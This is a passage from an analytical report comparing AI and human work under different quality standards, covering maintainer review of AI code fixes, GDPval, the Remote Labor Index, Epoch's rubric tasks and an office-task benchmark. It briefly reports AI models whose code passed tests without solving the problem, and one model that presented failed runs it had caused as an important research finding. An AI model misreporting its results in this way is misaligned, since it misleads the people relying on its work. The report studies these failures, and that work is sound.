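METR recruited four maintainers: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). Their projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

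The reviews took place on GitHub, where the projects do their normal work. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a change, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style. Hiding the author matters because reviewers may treat AI work differently. In a survey of reviewers, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 79.5% said they would probably accept tests added by a human without further explanation if the automated checks passed, compared with 61.5% for tests added by an AI.

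The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks on the old code, so METR told them the changes had passed tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which the AI systems had not been told to write. This made the review more lenient than a normal one.

METR counted nearly all changes that failed the benchmark's tests as rejections, without asking a maintainer. This would understate the AI's performance if the tests often failed good code. OpenAI has warned that the tests can fail valid solutions, because contributors write them to check one particular fix. To see how often this happened, maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes covering 27 problems, and found acceptable code for only one of the problems. Adjusting for this error rate hardly changed METR's results.

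### Correcting for the rejection of good work

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written changes, which their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. On average, though, they rated these changes 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably about details on which maintainers differ.

METR therefore divides each AI system's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a system's changes, its corrected rate is 34 / 0.68 = 50%. The test pass rate needs no such correction, because all the human changes passed the tests.

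The correction reduces the average gap between tests and maintainers from 34.9 percentage points to 24.2. These two numbers are enough to recover the average rates. With *A* for the share of AI changes that passed the tests and *M* for the share that the maintainers accepted,

*A* − *M* = 34.9

*A* − *M* / 0.68 = 24.2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.47 · *M* = 10.7, so *M* is about 23% and *A* about 58%.

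| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Accepted, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written changes | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| AI-written changes, average of five models | 58% | 23% | 33% |

The maintainers thus accepted about 40% of the AI changes that had passed the tests, or 58% after the correction. METR says in its summary that roughly half would not be merged even after the correction, which slightly overstates the corrected rejection rate of 42%.

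The sample of 47 human changes is small, and METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty this causes. The true human acceptance rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would still leave a corrected gap of 16 to 30 points. The division also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good changes but never accept bad ones. If they accepted one in ten bad changes that had passed the tests, the AI's corrected rate would be about 29% instead of 33%, which would not close the gap either.

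All three projects showed the gap, which was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, the differences may reflect the reviewers more than the projects. The maintainers did not become noticeably stricter or more lenient after seeing code from different models for the same problem.

### Why they rejected changes that passed

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. The mildest was poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. The others were that the change broke other code or did not properly solve the problem. In those cases, code that did not work had passed the tests, so the maintainers were partly catching mistakes and not just applying a higher standard.

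The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 problems, compared with 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Maintainers accepted many more of its changes, but they also found more cases in which its code passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 problems, yet its acceptance rate was hardly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Many changes that would previously have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality.

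GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63. Despite the similar test results, METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

The human solutions in this sample changed only about 17 lines of code on average. In an earlier study, METR (2025) gave an AI agent 18 problems from two large projects, where the human solutions averaged more than 500 lines. The agent's code often passed all the tests but, as METR (2025) put it in a progress report, "very rarely passed manual review". METR's own staff reviewed the code, so the worse result may be due to stricter reviewers as well as larger changes.

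### From 50 minutes to 8

METR also fitted success-duration curves to both sets of verdicts and read off the 50% time horizons.

| Model | Horizon by the tests | Horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

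METR estimates that scoring by tests instead of maintainer acceptance overstates the length of task AI can do by a factor of roughly seven for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about twenty for GPT-5. Both are smaller than the fortyfold reduction in the worker survey when the standard rises from minimally sufficient to average work. The success rate drops more in METR's comparison, by an average of 35 percentage points versus ten in the survey, but task length changes less because success on software problems falls more steeply with length.

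METR regards these horizons as less stable than those from its own tasks. SWE-bench Verified gives human completion times only as estimated ranges, and METR replaced each range with a single value, such as 30 minutes for the range from 15 minutes to an hour. The problems also cover a narrow span of lengths, so METR had to extend the curve beyond most of the data to find the 50% point. The average difference between the two horizons is 27 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 20 minutes to more than four hours. METR's chart labels these numbers as hours, evidently by mistake. METR treats only the existence of a large gap as well established.

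The eight-minute horizon may also be too low, because METR does not mention applying the 68% correction to the horizons. With the correction, a 34% acceptance rate from maintainers would count as a 50% success rate. If Claude Sonnet 4.5's curve were as steep as the one implied by GPT-5's horizons on METR's own tasks, its corrected horizon would be about 18 minutes. The tests would then overstate its horizon by a factor of about three.

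### Do newer models close the gap?

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. As of November 16, 2026, METR's *Notes*, a list of its less formal research, included no repeat of the study with later models.

According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Becker expects gaps of this size to close quickly because AI capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace a sevenfold gain takes 8 to 17 months, so a model from late 2026 might have a 50-minute horizon by the maintainers' standard. But its horizon by the tests would also have grown, so the gap between the two standards could be just as wide.

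Later models have at least been tested against standards that maintainers wrote. FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers set problems from their own projects and listed what a change must do. Some items are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the agent works on its own and gets zero if it fails any blocker. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all items that it meets.

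In June 2026, Lu and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on the full set of 150 problems but only 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger problems and 43% more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5% on version 2.0, and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 53.3% to 42.8%. The score of Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell much further, from 47.5% to 26.3%.

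No change can score more than 100%, so at least 45.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's attempts must have cleared every blocker. This is much higher than the 23% acceptance rate in METR's study, even though Cognition chose hard problems, and it suggests that newer models meet maintainers' requirements far more often. It does not show whether the gap between passing the tests and being accepted has narrowed, because Cognition published neither a tests-only success rate for the same code nor a score for human contributors.

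Two other studies give reasons for doubt. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with the older Claude Sonnet 4 on 300 problems from a related benchmark. Opus 4.6 solved 133 and Sonnet 4 solved 108. On the 71 problems that both solved, automated analysis found no consistent improvement in code quality. A comparison of two DeepSeek models gave the same result. However, software that looks for known faults is a poor substitute for a maintainer and could easily miss better design.

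*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses an interruption in access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to compare developers' pull requests with and without the model. The share that projects merged was 1.4 percentage points higher when developers had access (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). But about 70% of the pull requests were to the developers' own projects, where they may not have needed an outside maintainer's approval. After access returned, only 27% of their pull requests named the model, which would also make any benefit look smaller.

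### What a round of revision might add

METR does not claim that AI systems cannot meet the maintainers' standard. Each system had one attempt, while human contributors normally get comments and try again. Better instructions might also fix many of the code quality problems.

The maintainers' ratings give a rough idea of how much revision could help. Maintainers also estimated how far each change had got towards being mergeable, and METR recalculated the results counting 80% of the way as a pass. The average gap between the tests and the uncorrected ratings fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so about 34% of AI changes met the lower mark, compared with the 23% that maintainers would have merged. If feedback fixed all of these near misses and nothing else, about a third of the gap would disappear. But 85% of human changes also met the lower mark, so the AI's corrected rate rises only from 33% to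 about 40%. Feedback could fix worse changes too, particularly when the maintainer can point to the exact mistake.

Evidence from real projects is harder to interpret. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that 15.4% of merged AI pull requests had needed explicit feedback or direct edits from a reviewer. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that pull requests were more likely to be merged when reviewers engaged with them. The number of revisions explained little by itself; it mattered more whether they moved towards what the reviewer wanted. But reviewers may spend more time on changes that already look promising, so neither study shows how many rejected changes would be accepted after a second attempt. A direct test would be to return the rejected changes from METR's study to the AI with the maintainers' comments, then have the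 maintainers review the new versions without knowing their source.

AI changes are merged less often than human ones even when they can be revised. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Davis, 2026) examined 2,260 pull requests meant to make software run more efficiently, collected up to June 2026. Projects merged 54.4% of those from AI agents and 73.3% of those from people. The agents and people worked on different problems, so this 19-point difference is not directly comparable with METR's.

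A merge does not guarantee good code either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged AI pull requests and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human pull requests in the same projects. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged AI fixes for slow or wasteful code and found that nine brought no significant improvement or made performance worse. A maintainer can easily judge a change's style by reading it, but has to run and measure it to find out whether it makes the program faster.

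## Other standards for professional work

Most professional work has neither automated tests nor a maintainer who knows what the project needs. To set a realistic pass mark for reports, designs and spreadsheets, researchers have turned to other people whose jobs involve judging work. OpenAI has experts compare AI work with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI ask whether a client would accept it. Epoch AI grades AI work against the requirements it sets for its own staff.

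### Comparison with a professional

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations whose work happens mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based the tasks on things they had produced at work. Each task consists of a request, often with files such as spreadsheets, photos or design drawings, and the professional's finished product. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and the longest take several weeks.

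OpenAI published results for 220 of these tasks. Other experts from the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, spending over an hour on each comparison. Each AI model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The experts may sometimes have guessed which work came from an AI, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

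Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025, did best. The experts rated 47.6% of its work at least as good as the professional's. It was strongest on appearance, such as the layout of slides, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and getting calculations right. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, some of which were easy to prevent. When the researchers told the same model to check its documents by viewing them as images, among other things, the black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs vanished, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

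These levels are more than a year old. OpenAI's models had been improving roughly linearly on the test, so current models would very probably score higher.

GDPval's quality threshold is the report the professional produced, so a usable AI report fails if the professional's is excellent, and a mediocre one can pass if the professional's is careless. Employers may therefore have been able to use much more than 47.6% of Claude's work, since many of the losing reports may have been good enough to send out. The usable share could also be lower in a real office, because GDPval's requests contain all the necessary background, and the models did worse when the researchers gave them less of it.

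### What ties do to the score

The 47.6% includes ties, where the expert found the two pieces of work equally good. The professional won the other 52.4% of comparisons. How much the AI's score depends on the ties can be worked out for any number of them:

| Share of ties | Ties count as successes | Ties count as half | Ties count as failures | Score of an exactly equal AI, ties as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
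| 0% | 47.6% | 47.6% | 47.6% | 50% |
| 10% | 47.6% | 42.6% | 37.6% | 55% |
| 20% | 47.6% | 37.6% | 27.6% | 60% |

The last column shows why an AI can score near 50% and still be well behind professionals. An AI as good as the professional wins as often as it loses. If 20% of comparisons are ties, it wins 40% and loses 40%, so it scores 60% when ties count as successes. An AI that scored 47.6% would then be well behind. Counting each tie as half a success avoids the problem, because an equally good AI then always scores 50%.

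Whether to count a tie as a success depends on the decision. An employer who would be happy with a professional's work should count it as one, while an employer who wants AI to improve on the current work should count it as a failure.

The experts often disagreed with each other. Two of them gave the same verdict 71% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random between two pieces of work. An automated grader that OpenAI trained agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

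Agreement of 71% implies an error rate of 18%. Ignoring ties, an AI whose work was actually better in 20% of comparisons would then appear to win 31% of them. For an apparent figure of 47.6%, the true figure would be only slightly lower, at about 46%.

### Acceptance by a client

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects, including 3D modelling, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Most of the projects came from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, who sold samples of their past work to the researchers. Each project includes a brief, the files needed to do the job and the freelancer's finished work. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and a few very long ones raise the average to 28.9 hours.

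An evaluator studies the brief, compares the AI's work with the freelancer's and gives it one of three scores:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | It falls short of the freelancer's work, and a reasonable client would not accept it |
| 2 | It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's work, and a reasonable client would accept it |
| 3 | It meets the standard for a 2 and is better overall than the freelancer's work |

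The automation rate is the share of projects that score 2 or 3. The scale combines whether a client would accept the work with whether it is as good as the freelancer's, and work can meet the first standard without meeting the second. For example, a client might gladly pay for a logo slightly worse than the freelancer's, and neither a 1 nor a 2 quite describes that logo. The freelancer's version may also be a demanding comparison, because people probably choose good samples of their work to sell.

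Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading with detailed rubrics (lists of required items) but gave up on them because some work, particularly in design, could satisfy the items and still look unprofessional. They decided that an overall judgement was closer to how a client evaluates work.

At launch in October 2025, the best agent automated six of 240 projects, or 2.5%, far below the 47.6% on GDPval from the same year. Both tests require work at least as good as a professional's, so the kind of work probably explains much of the difference. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing and web searches, which AI already did fairly well. Freelance projects often call for other work, such as making a 3D model or editing a video.

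The choice of projects may also make the score lower than for remote work as a whole. The researchers left out work that evaluators could not easily inspect on a web page, such as back-end programming, and programming is one of AI's strengths. But they also left out projects that require contact with other people, which would probably be hard for AI.

Evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, compared with 71% on GDPval. High agreement is expected when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The figure shows that evaluators rarely passed work their colleagues would have failed, but it is little evidence of whether they would pick the same six projects as successes.

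### Why clients would refuse the work

According to a reader's comment under *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the work was below a professional standard in 45.6% of the index's early failures, and it was incomplete or had malformed files in 35.7%. Missing work and malformed files are as obvious as a program that does not run. Falling below a professional standard is a matter of quality, and a more lenient client might have accepted some of that work.

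The Center for AI Safety's mid-2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, gives examples of work that looks finished but still fails. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made a much better ring than earlier systems, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded. Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was bare and misshapen.

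Someone who looked only at the bathroom picture might have accepted it. The evaluator has to open the 3D file in the right program to notice the problem, and AI systems are still weak at this kind of computer use.

The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators. The researchers set the judge's pass mark so that it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier models, as the human evaluators had. When they used it on two newer models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. The judge put the models in nearly the right order, so it could help show which of two systems is better, but not how much of their work a client would accept.

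### From six projects to 38

The best automation rate has risen more than sixfold since launch. The project counts here follow from the published percentages.

| System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Chance cannot explain the increase. The 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 5% for the best agent at launch and 12% to 21% for Fable 5.

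Fable 5's first published score was slightly different, at 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report from July. That score covered only 218 projects because US export controls interrupted the test. Even if the model had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%, still well ahead of Opus 4.8.

Some of the progress may have come from better working conditions. The three newest models had up to 24 hours for each project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The Center for AI Safety says the critic improved the results because agents tend to overrate their own work. The differences between the launch results and the later ones therefore reflect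 both the models and their working conditions. That is reasonable for a client, who cares only about the finished work, but it makes the models' own improvement harder to measure.

The AI systems' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time the freelancer had needed increased, so a feasible task length can't be meaningfully defined for them. The exact slopes are uncertain because each model had only 15 to 38 successes, but the result fits the nearly flat curve in the worker survey, and here evaluators had a human version to compare with. The Center for AI Safety gives the example of transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly and AI still cannot do, whereas AI can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

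### An employer's full list

Epoch AI tests AI models on tasks from its own work and scores them with a rubric, whereas the Remote Labor Index uses an overall judgement. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October 2026 round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, received about as much background as a new employee would, and made one attempt at each task without human help.

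The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Hong and colleagues still counted every task as failed, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision had it come from an employee. On their scale, only a score of 100% means a task is ready to hand over.

The missing 35% can include the part that matters most. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. It limited the length of their responses so severely that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An AI could meet many rubric items in such a task, such as working code and tidy charts, and still reach a false conclusion. In a design task, Fable 5.1 made a cluttered graph despite having many examples of Epoch's style, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

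*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covers six recent models. None of them completed any task to the employee standard, which is the quality Epoch expects from its own staff. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against this standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Two Claude models reached a contractor's level in analysing a data center. This standard is lower than an employee's, but work that meets it can still be worth paying for. Companies often buy contractors' work that they would not accept as final from their own staff, because an employee can check it and adapt it to their needs.

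Hong also found that the models preferred their own work to better human work. An AI that cannot tell which version is better will not know what to revise, however many attempts it has.

Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from Epoch's October round because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. Requiring success only "most of the time" is a modest standard, but it can be enough for charts because a person can often see at a glance whether one is usable.

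Dropping tasks that AI has mastered makes room for harder ones, but it also hides some progress. If the chart had stayed in as a twelfth task with a score of 100%, the leading average would have been 68% instead of 65%. More importantly, AI would have met Epoch's standard on one task in twelve instead of none. An employer who wants to follow AI's progress over several years should keep mastered tasks on the list.

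### Why 65% of the items can mean no finished work

A rubric score gives partial credit, while Epoch's standard requires everything. The two results move apart quickly as the number of items grows. Suppose a rubric has ten items, and the AI has a 65% chance of passing each one regardless of how it does on the others. Its average score is 65%, but its chance of passing all ten is

0.65¹⁰ ≈ 0.013

or about 1.3%. With twenty items, the chance would be about 0.02%. To pass all ten items half the time, the AI would need a 93% chance on each.

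Real items are rarely independent. An AI that misunderstands the request tends to fail many items at once, and one that understands it tends to pass many. This bunches the failures into fewer pieces of work and leaves more of them complete. All four cases below have the same average score of 65%:

| How the passes fall | Work that passes all ten items |
|---|---|
| Every piece of work passes six or seven items | 0% |
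| Each item passes or fails independently | 1.3% |
| Items pass 90% of the time on half the tasks and 40% on the other half | 17% |
| 65% of the work passes everything and the rest passes nothing | 65% |

An average score of 65% is therefore compatible with any rate of complete success from zero to 65%, so researchers have to count complete successes directly, as Epoch did. Epoch found none in 11 tasks, which gives only a rough estimate of the true success rate. If those tasks are a fair sample of Epoch's work, the result rules out a success rate above about 24% with 95% confidence.

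Requiring every item can also make steady progress look sudden. If the items are independent and the AI's chance on each rises in equal steps of ten percentage points, the rate of complete success barely moves at first and then leaps:

| Chance of passing each item | Chance of passing all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 75% | 5.6% |
| 85% | 20% |
| 95% | 60% |

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made this argument about language models in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Other researchers had reported that some abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, appeared abruptly as models grew. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that much of the abruptness came from scoring an answer as right only if every digit was right. When they gave credit for nearly correct answers, the improvement was gradual.

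The jump is still real for an employer who can use only complete work. When the AI's chance on each item has risen from 65% to 85%, four in five pieces of work still fail, and the employer may decide that the technology has stalled. A further rise to 95% brings the success rate to 60%. Tracking the average rubric score as well would have given the employer some warning.

Partial credit can mislead in the other direction if the last few items are the hardest. Hong and colleagues warn that their 65% score may come from the easier items, such as suggesting promising research topics, while designing a workable experiment is much harder. Going from 65% to 75% may then take less progress than going from 90% to 100%.

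### Office tasks that people also did poorly

A rubric can be so strict that people fail it too. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a July study from the Chinese technology company Baidu, uses 100 tasks built from requests that office workers proposed. The AI has to edit or create documents, spreadsheets and presentations, the sort of job a manager might give an intern. The tasks take people 2.3 hours on average.

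A program grades the files. It first checks whether they open, can be edited and are usable in practice, with about two such checks per task. If the work fails any of these, the score is zero. Otherwise the program adds up points for completed requirements, subtracts points for unwanted changes and divides the result by the maximum:

score = *U* · max(0, points earned − penalties) / maximum points

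Here *U* is 1 if the work passes every usability check and 0 if it does not. An AI that earns 12 of 20 points but loses 4 for damage elsewhere in the document scores 8/20, or 40%. If the file does not open, the same work scores 0. This method combines a strict minimum with partial credit above it, much as a maintainer might refuse a change for one serious fault but otherwise weigh the smaller ones.

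| Worker | Average score out of 100 | Tasks scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| People | 27.8 | 29% |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.9 | not stated |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.5 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.5 | 50% |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.8 | 51% |

The human score is low even though Zhou and colleagues used the best of at least two people's attempts at each task. A single worker would have scored less. The researchers had also interviewed these people, tested their office skills and paid them under a scheme that rewarded quality.

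The best model scored 17.9 out of 100, nearly two thirds as many points as the best human attempts. Without that comparison, its work would seem almost worthless. But the low human scores also cast doubt on the rubric. Since 29% of the better human attempts scored zero, either these people often did unusable work or some of the checks are stricter than a real manager would be.

Complete failures, meaning tasks that scored zero, account for part of the gap between people and AI. Without them, people averaged about 39 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 29. If DeepSeek had scored zero only as often as people did, its overall score would have been about 20.6 instead of 14.5, closing nearly half of the gap.

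All the models came from Chinese developers, so the results do not show how the leading American models would have done. The AI systems were much cheaper than people, with GLM-5.2 costing about $1.50 per task compared with an estimated $6.86 for human work.

Scores fell as tasks got longer for both people and AI, and Zhou and colleagues describe the fall as steeper for AI. The Center for AI Safety found the opposite for freelance projects. One likely reason for the difference is that the office tasks resemble each other. A longer one usually has more of the same work, with more chances to damage the file, so length is a fair guide to difficulty. The freelance projects vary so much that the kind of work matters more than the hours. The scoring may also contribute, if longer tasks have more requirements to miss.

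### The scores side by side

The table covers the four evaluations in this section, along with the worker survey and METR's study of software maintainers. Dates in the last column refer to either the newest models or the published result.

| Evaluation | Type of task | Judge | Pass mark | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker survey | Written tasks, median 2.75 hours | A worker in the occupation | A manager would use it without edits | 60%, average of 41 models (to August 2025) |
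| METR's maintainer study | Fixes to open-source software | The project's maintainers | They would merge it | 33% after correction, average of five models (to September 2025) |
| GDPval | Single professional tasks, average 7 hours | Experts in the occupation | At least as good as a professional's work | 47.6%, Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance projects, median 11.5 hours | Trained evaluators | A reasonable client would accept it in place of the freelancer's | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) |
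| Epoch's automation reports | Epoch's own research and design work | Graders using a rubric | Every item that Epoch expects of an employee | No task passed; 82% average, Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) |
| OmegaUse-OfficeVal | Office documents, average 2.3 hours | A program | None; partial credit if the file is usable | 17.9 out of 100, GLM-5.2 (July 2026) |

These evaluations use different tasks, and harder tasks lower scores just as a higher pass mark does, so scores alone can't rank the standards from lenient to strict. The effect of task difficulty can be large. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index had similar pass marks, but their scores in the same year were 47.6% and 2.5%, respectively.

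The numbers also measure different things. The 15.8% is a share of projects, and the 17.9 is an average of partial scores. Epoch's results include both measures for the same work, and one is 82% while the other is zero.

Good human workers don't score 100% on every test either. On GDPval, a professional compared with an equally good one would score about 50% if ties were rare. Maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes that METR showed them, and people scored 27.8 on the office tasks. In the Remote Labor Index, the freelancer's own work is the standard, so it passes by definition, but a second freelancer given the same brief might well fall short of it. The worker survey has no human score. An AI score of 40% could therefore be above the human level on one test and far below it on another.

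The tools an AI can use also affect its score. Zhou and colleagues tested one model, Kimi K2.6, on the same office tasks in several setups. It scored 14.4 when it could edit the files only with code, and 0.8 when it could only click and type on the screen.

To measure how much a stricter standard lowers AI's success rate, researchers have to apply several standards to the same work, as the worker survey did with its scores of 7, 8 and 9 and METR did with tests and maintainers. The Remote Labor Index already collects some of the data needed. Its evaluators record whether each accepted project matches the freelancer's work or is better, so publishing the two shares separately would give success rates at two quality thresholds for the same projects.

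## How fast AI is improving at each quality level

The newest models in the worker survey date from August 2025, so an employer using its results today needs to know how quickly AI has been improving. For frontier models from mid-2024 to the third quarter of 2025, Mertens and colleagues measure how long it takes for the failure rate on tasks of a fixed length to halve, and how long it takes for the feasible task length at a fixed required success rate to double.

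| Quality threshold | Failure rate halves in | Feasible task length doubles in |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 2.2–2.8 years | 2.7 months |
| Average | 2.3–3.1 years | 2.4 months |
| Superior | 3.2–4.5 years | 1.6 months |

Mertens and colleagues describe progress as faster at the stricter thresholds. The doubling times support this, but the halving times suggest the opposite, because failures decline most slowly at the strictest threshold.

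### Where the two numbers come from

For one-hour tasks at the minimally sufficient threshold, the frontier models' equation gives a failure rate of 33.6% in December 2024 and 25.2% a year later. If failures kept falling by a quarter every year, they would halve in

ln(2) / ln(33.6 / 25.2) = 2.4 years

Mertens and colleagues calculate how long failure rates take to halve on tasks of five minutes to 24 hours, using the same two dates for every calculation. Failure rates halve fastest on the shortest tasks. During the study period, success rates rose by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year.

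The doubling time follows from the same equation. Write δ for the yearly gain in log-odds and |β| for the size of the slope. A model released a year later has log-odds of success that are higher by δ at every task length. Doubling the length of the task lowers the log-odds by |β| · log₁₀(2). The success rate therefore stays the same if the length doubles every

12 · log₁₀(2) · |β| / δ months

With the survey's values of 0.308 for |β| and 0.411 for δ, this is 12 × 0.301 × 0.308 / 0.411, or 2.7 months.

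Because |β| is in the numerator of the doubling-time formula, a flat curve produces a short doubling time even if the AI improves slowly. With METR's slope of −1.08 and the same yearly gain, the length would double only every 9.5 months. Mertens and colleagues put their estimate at the fast end of existing ones, but it is fast largely because their curve is so flat. Kwa and colleagues' doubling time of seven months, combined with a slope of −1.08, implies a yearly gain of about 0.56 in log-odds. At a fixed task length, AI therefore improved faster on METR's tasks than on the survey's, even though the feasible length on METR's tasks doubled less than half as often.

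Errors in the workers' time estimates also shorten the estimated doubling time, because they flatten the curve without changing the yearly gain. If the true slope is about −0.5, the doubling time is 4.4 months. Mistaken verdicts matter less because they shrink the slope and the yearly gain by similar proportions, so the ratio between them hardly changes.

### Is progress faster at stricter standards?

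The halving time depends on the success rate as well as on the yearly gain. With *p* for the average success rate over the year, it is approximately

ln(2) / (δ · *p*) years

The halving time is long when the success rate is low, because even a large improvement removes only a small share of the AI's failures. As the success rate approaches 100%, the halving time falls toward ln(2) / 0.411, or 1.7 years.

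Mertens and colleagues publish the equation's coefficients only for the minimally sufficient threshold. For the other two thresholds, the values below reproduce the published halving and doubling times. The last two columns apply the coefficients to one-hour tasks.

| Quality threshold | Yearly gain in log-odds | Slope | Success, December 2024 | Success, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 0.41 | −0.31 | 66% | 75% |
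| Average | about 0.45 | about −0.30 | 55% | 65% |
| Superior | about 0.5 | about −0.22 | 32% | 44% |

The success rate for superior work rises by about 12 percentage points in a year, compared with 8 for minimally sufficient work. But the failure rate falls by a smaller proportion for superior work, dropping about a sixth (from 68% to about 56%), compared with about a quarter for minimally sufficient work (from 34% to about 26%).

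Progress was therefore 20% to 40% faster at the superior threshold, in both log-odds and percentage points. The doubling times exaggerate this difference because the curve for superior work is also flatter. The halving times make progress at that threshold look slower because AI initially produced so little superior work. An employer would get 12 more excellent reports in every hundred, but if they had to redo every report that wasn't excellent, they would still have most of that work to do.

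The evidence that average work improved faster than minimally sufficient work is weaker. When Mertens and colleagues compared all the 2025 models with all the older ones, the newer models' advantage on a task of median length was 0.37 in log-odds at both the minimally sufficient and average thresholds, and 0.44 at the superior threshold.

### Larger models and newer models

Newer models are often larger, so Mertens and colleagues estimated the effects of size (above or below 100 billion parameters) and release date (2025 or 2023–24) together. Developers do not disclose the size of some proprietary models, so the size split relies partly on estimates.

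| Quality threshold | Gain from larger size, 5-minute tasks | Gain from larger size, 40-hour tasks | Gain from newer release, 5-minute tasks | Gain from newer release, 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Superior | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

These gains, in log-odds, follow from the regression coefficients in the survey's appendix. At every threshold, a larger model helps much more with short tasks than with long ones. A newer model helps about equally with both. Its gain is slightly larger on long tasks, but chance could explain the difference.

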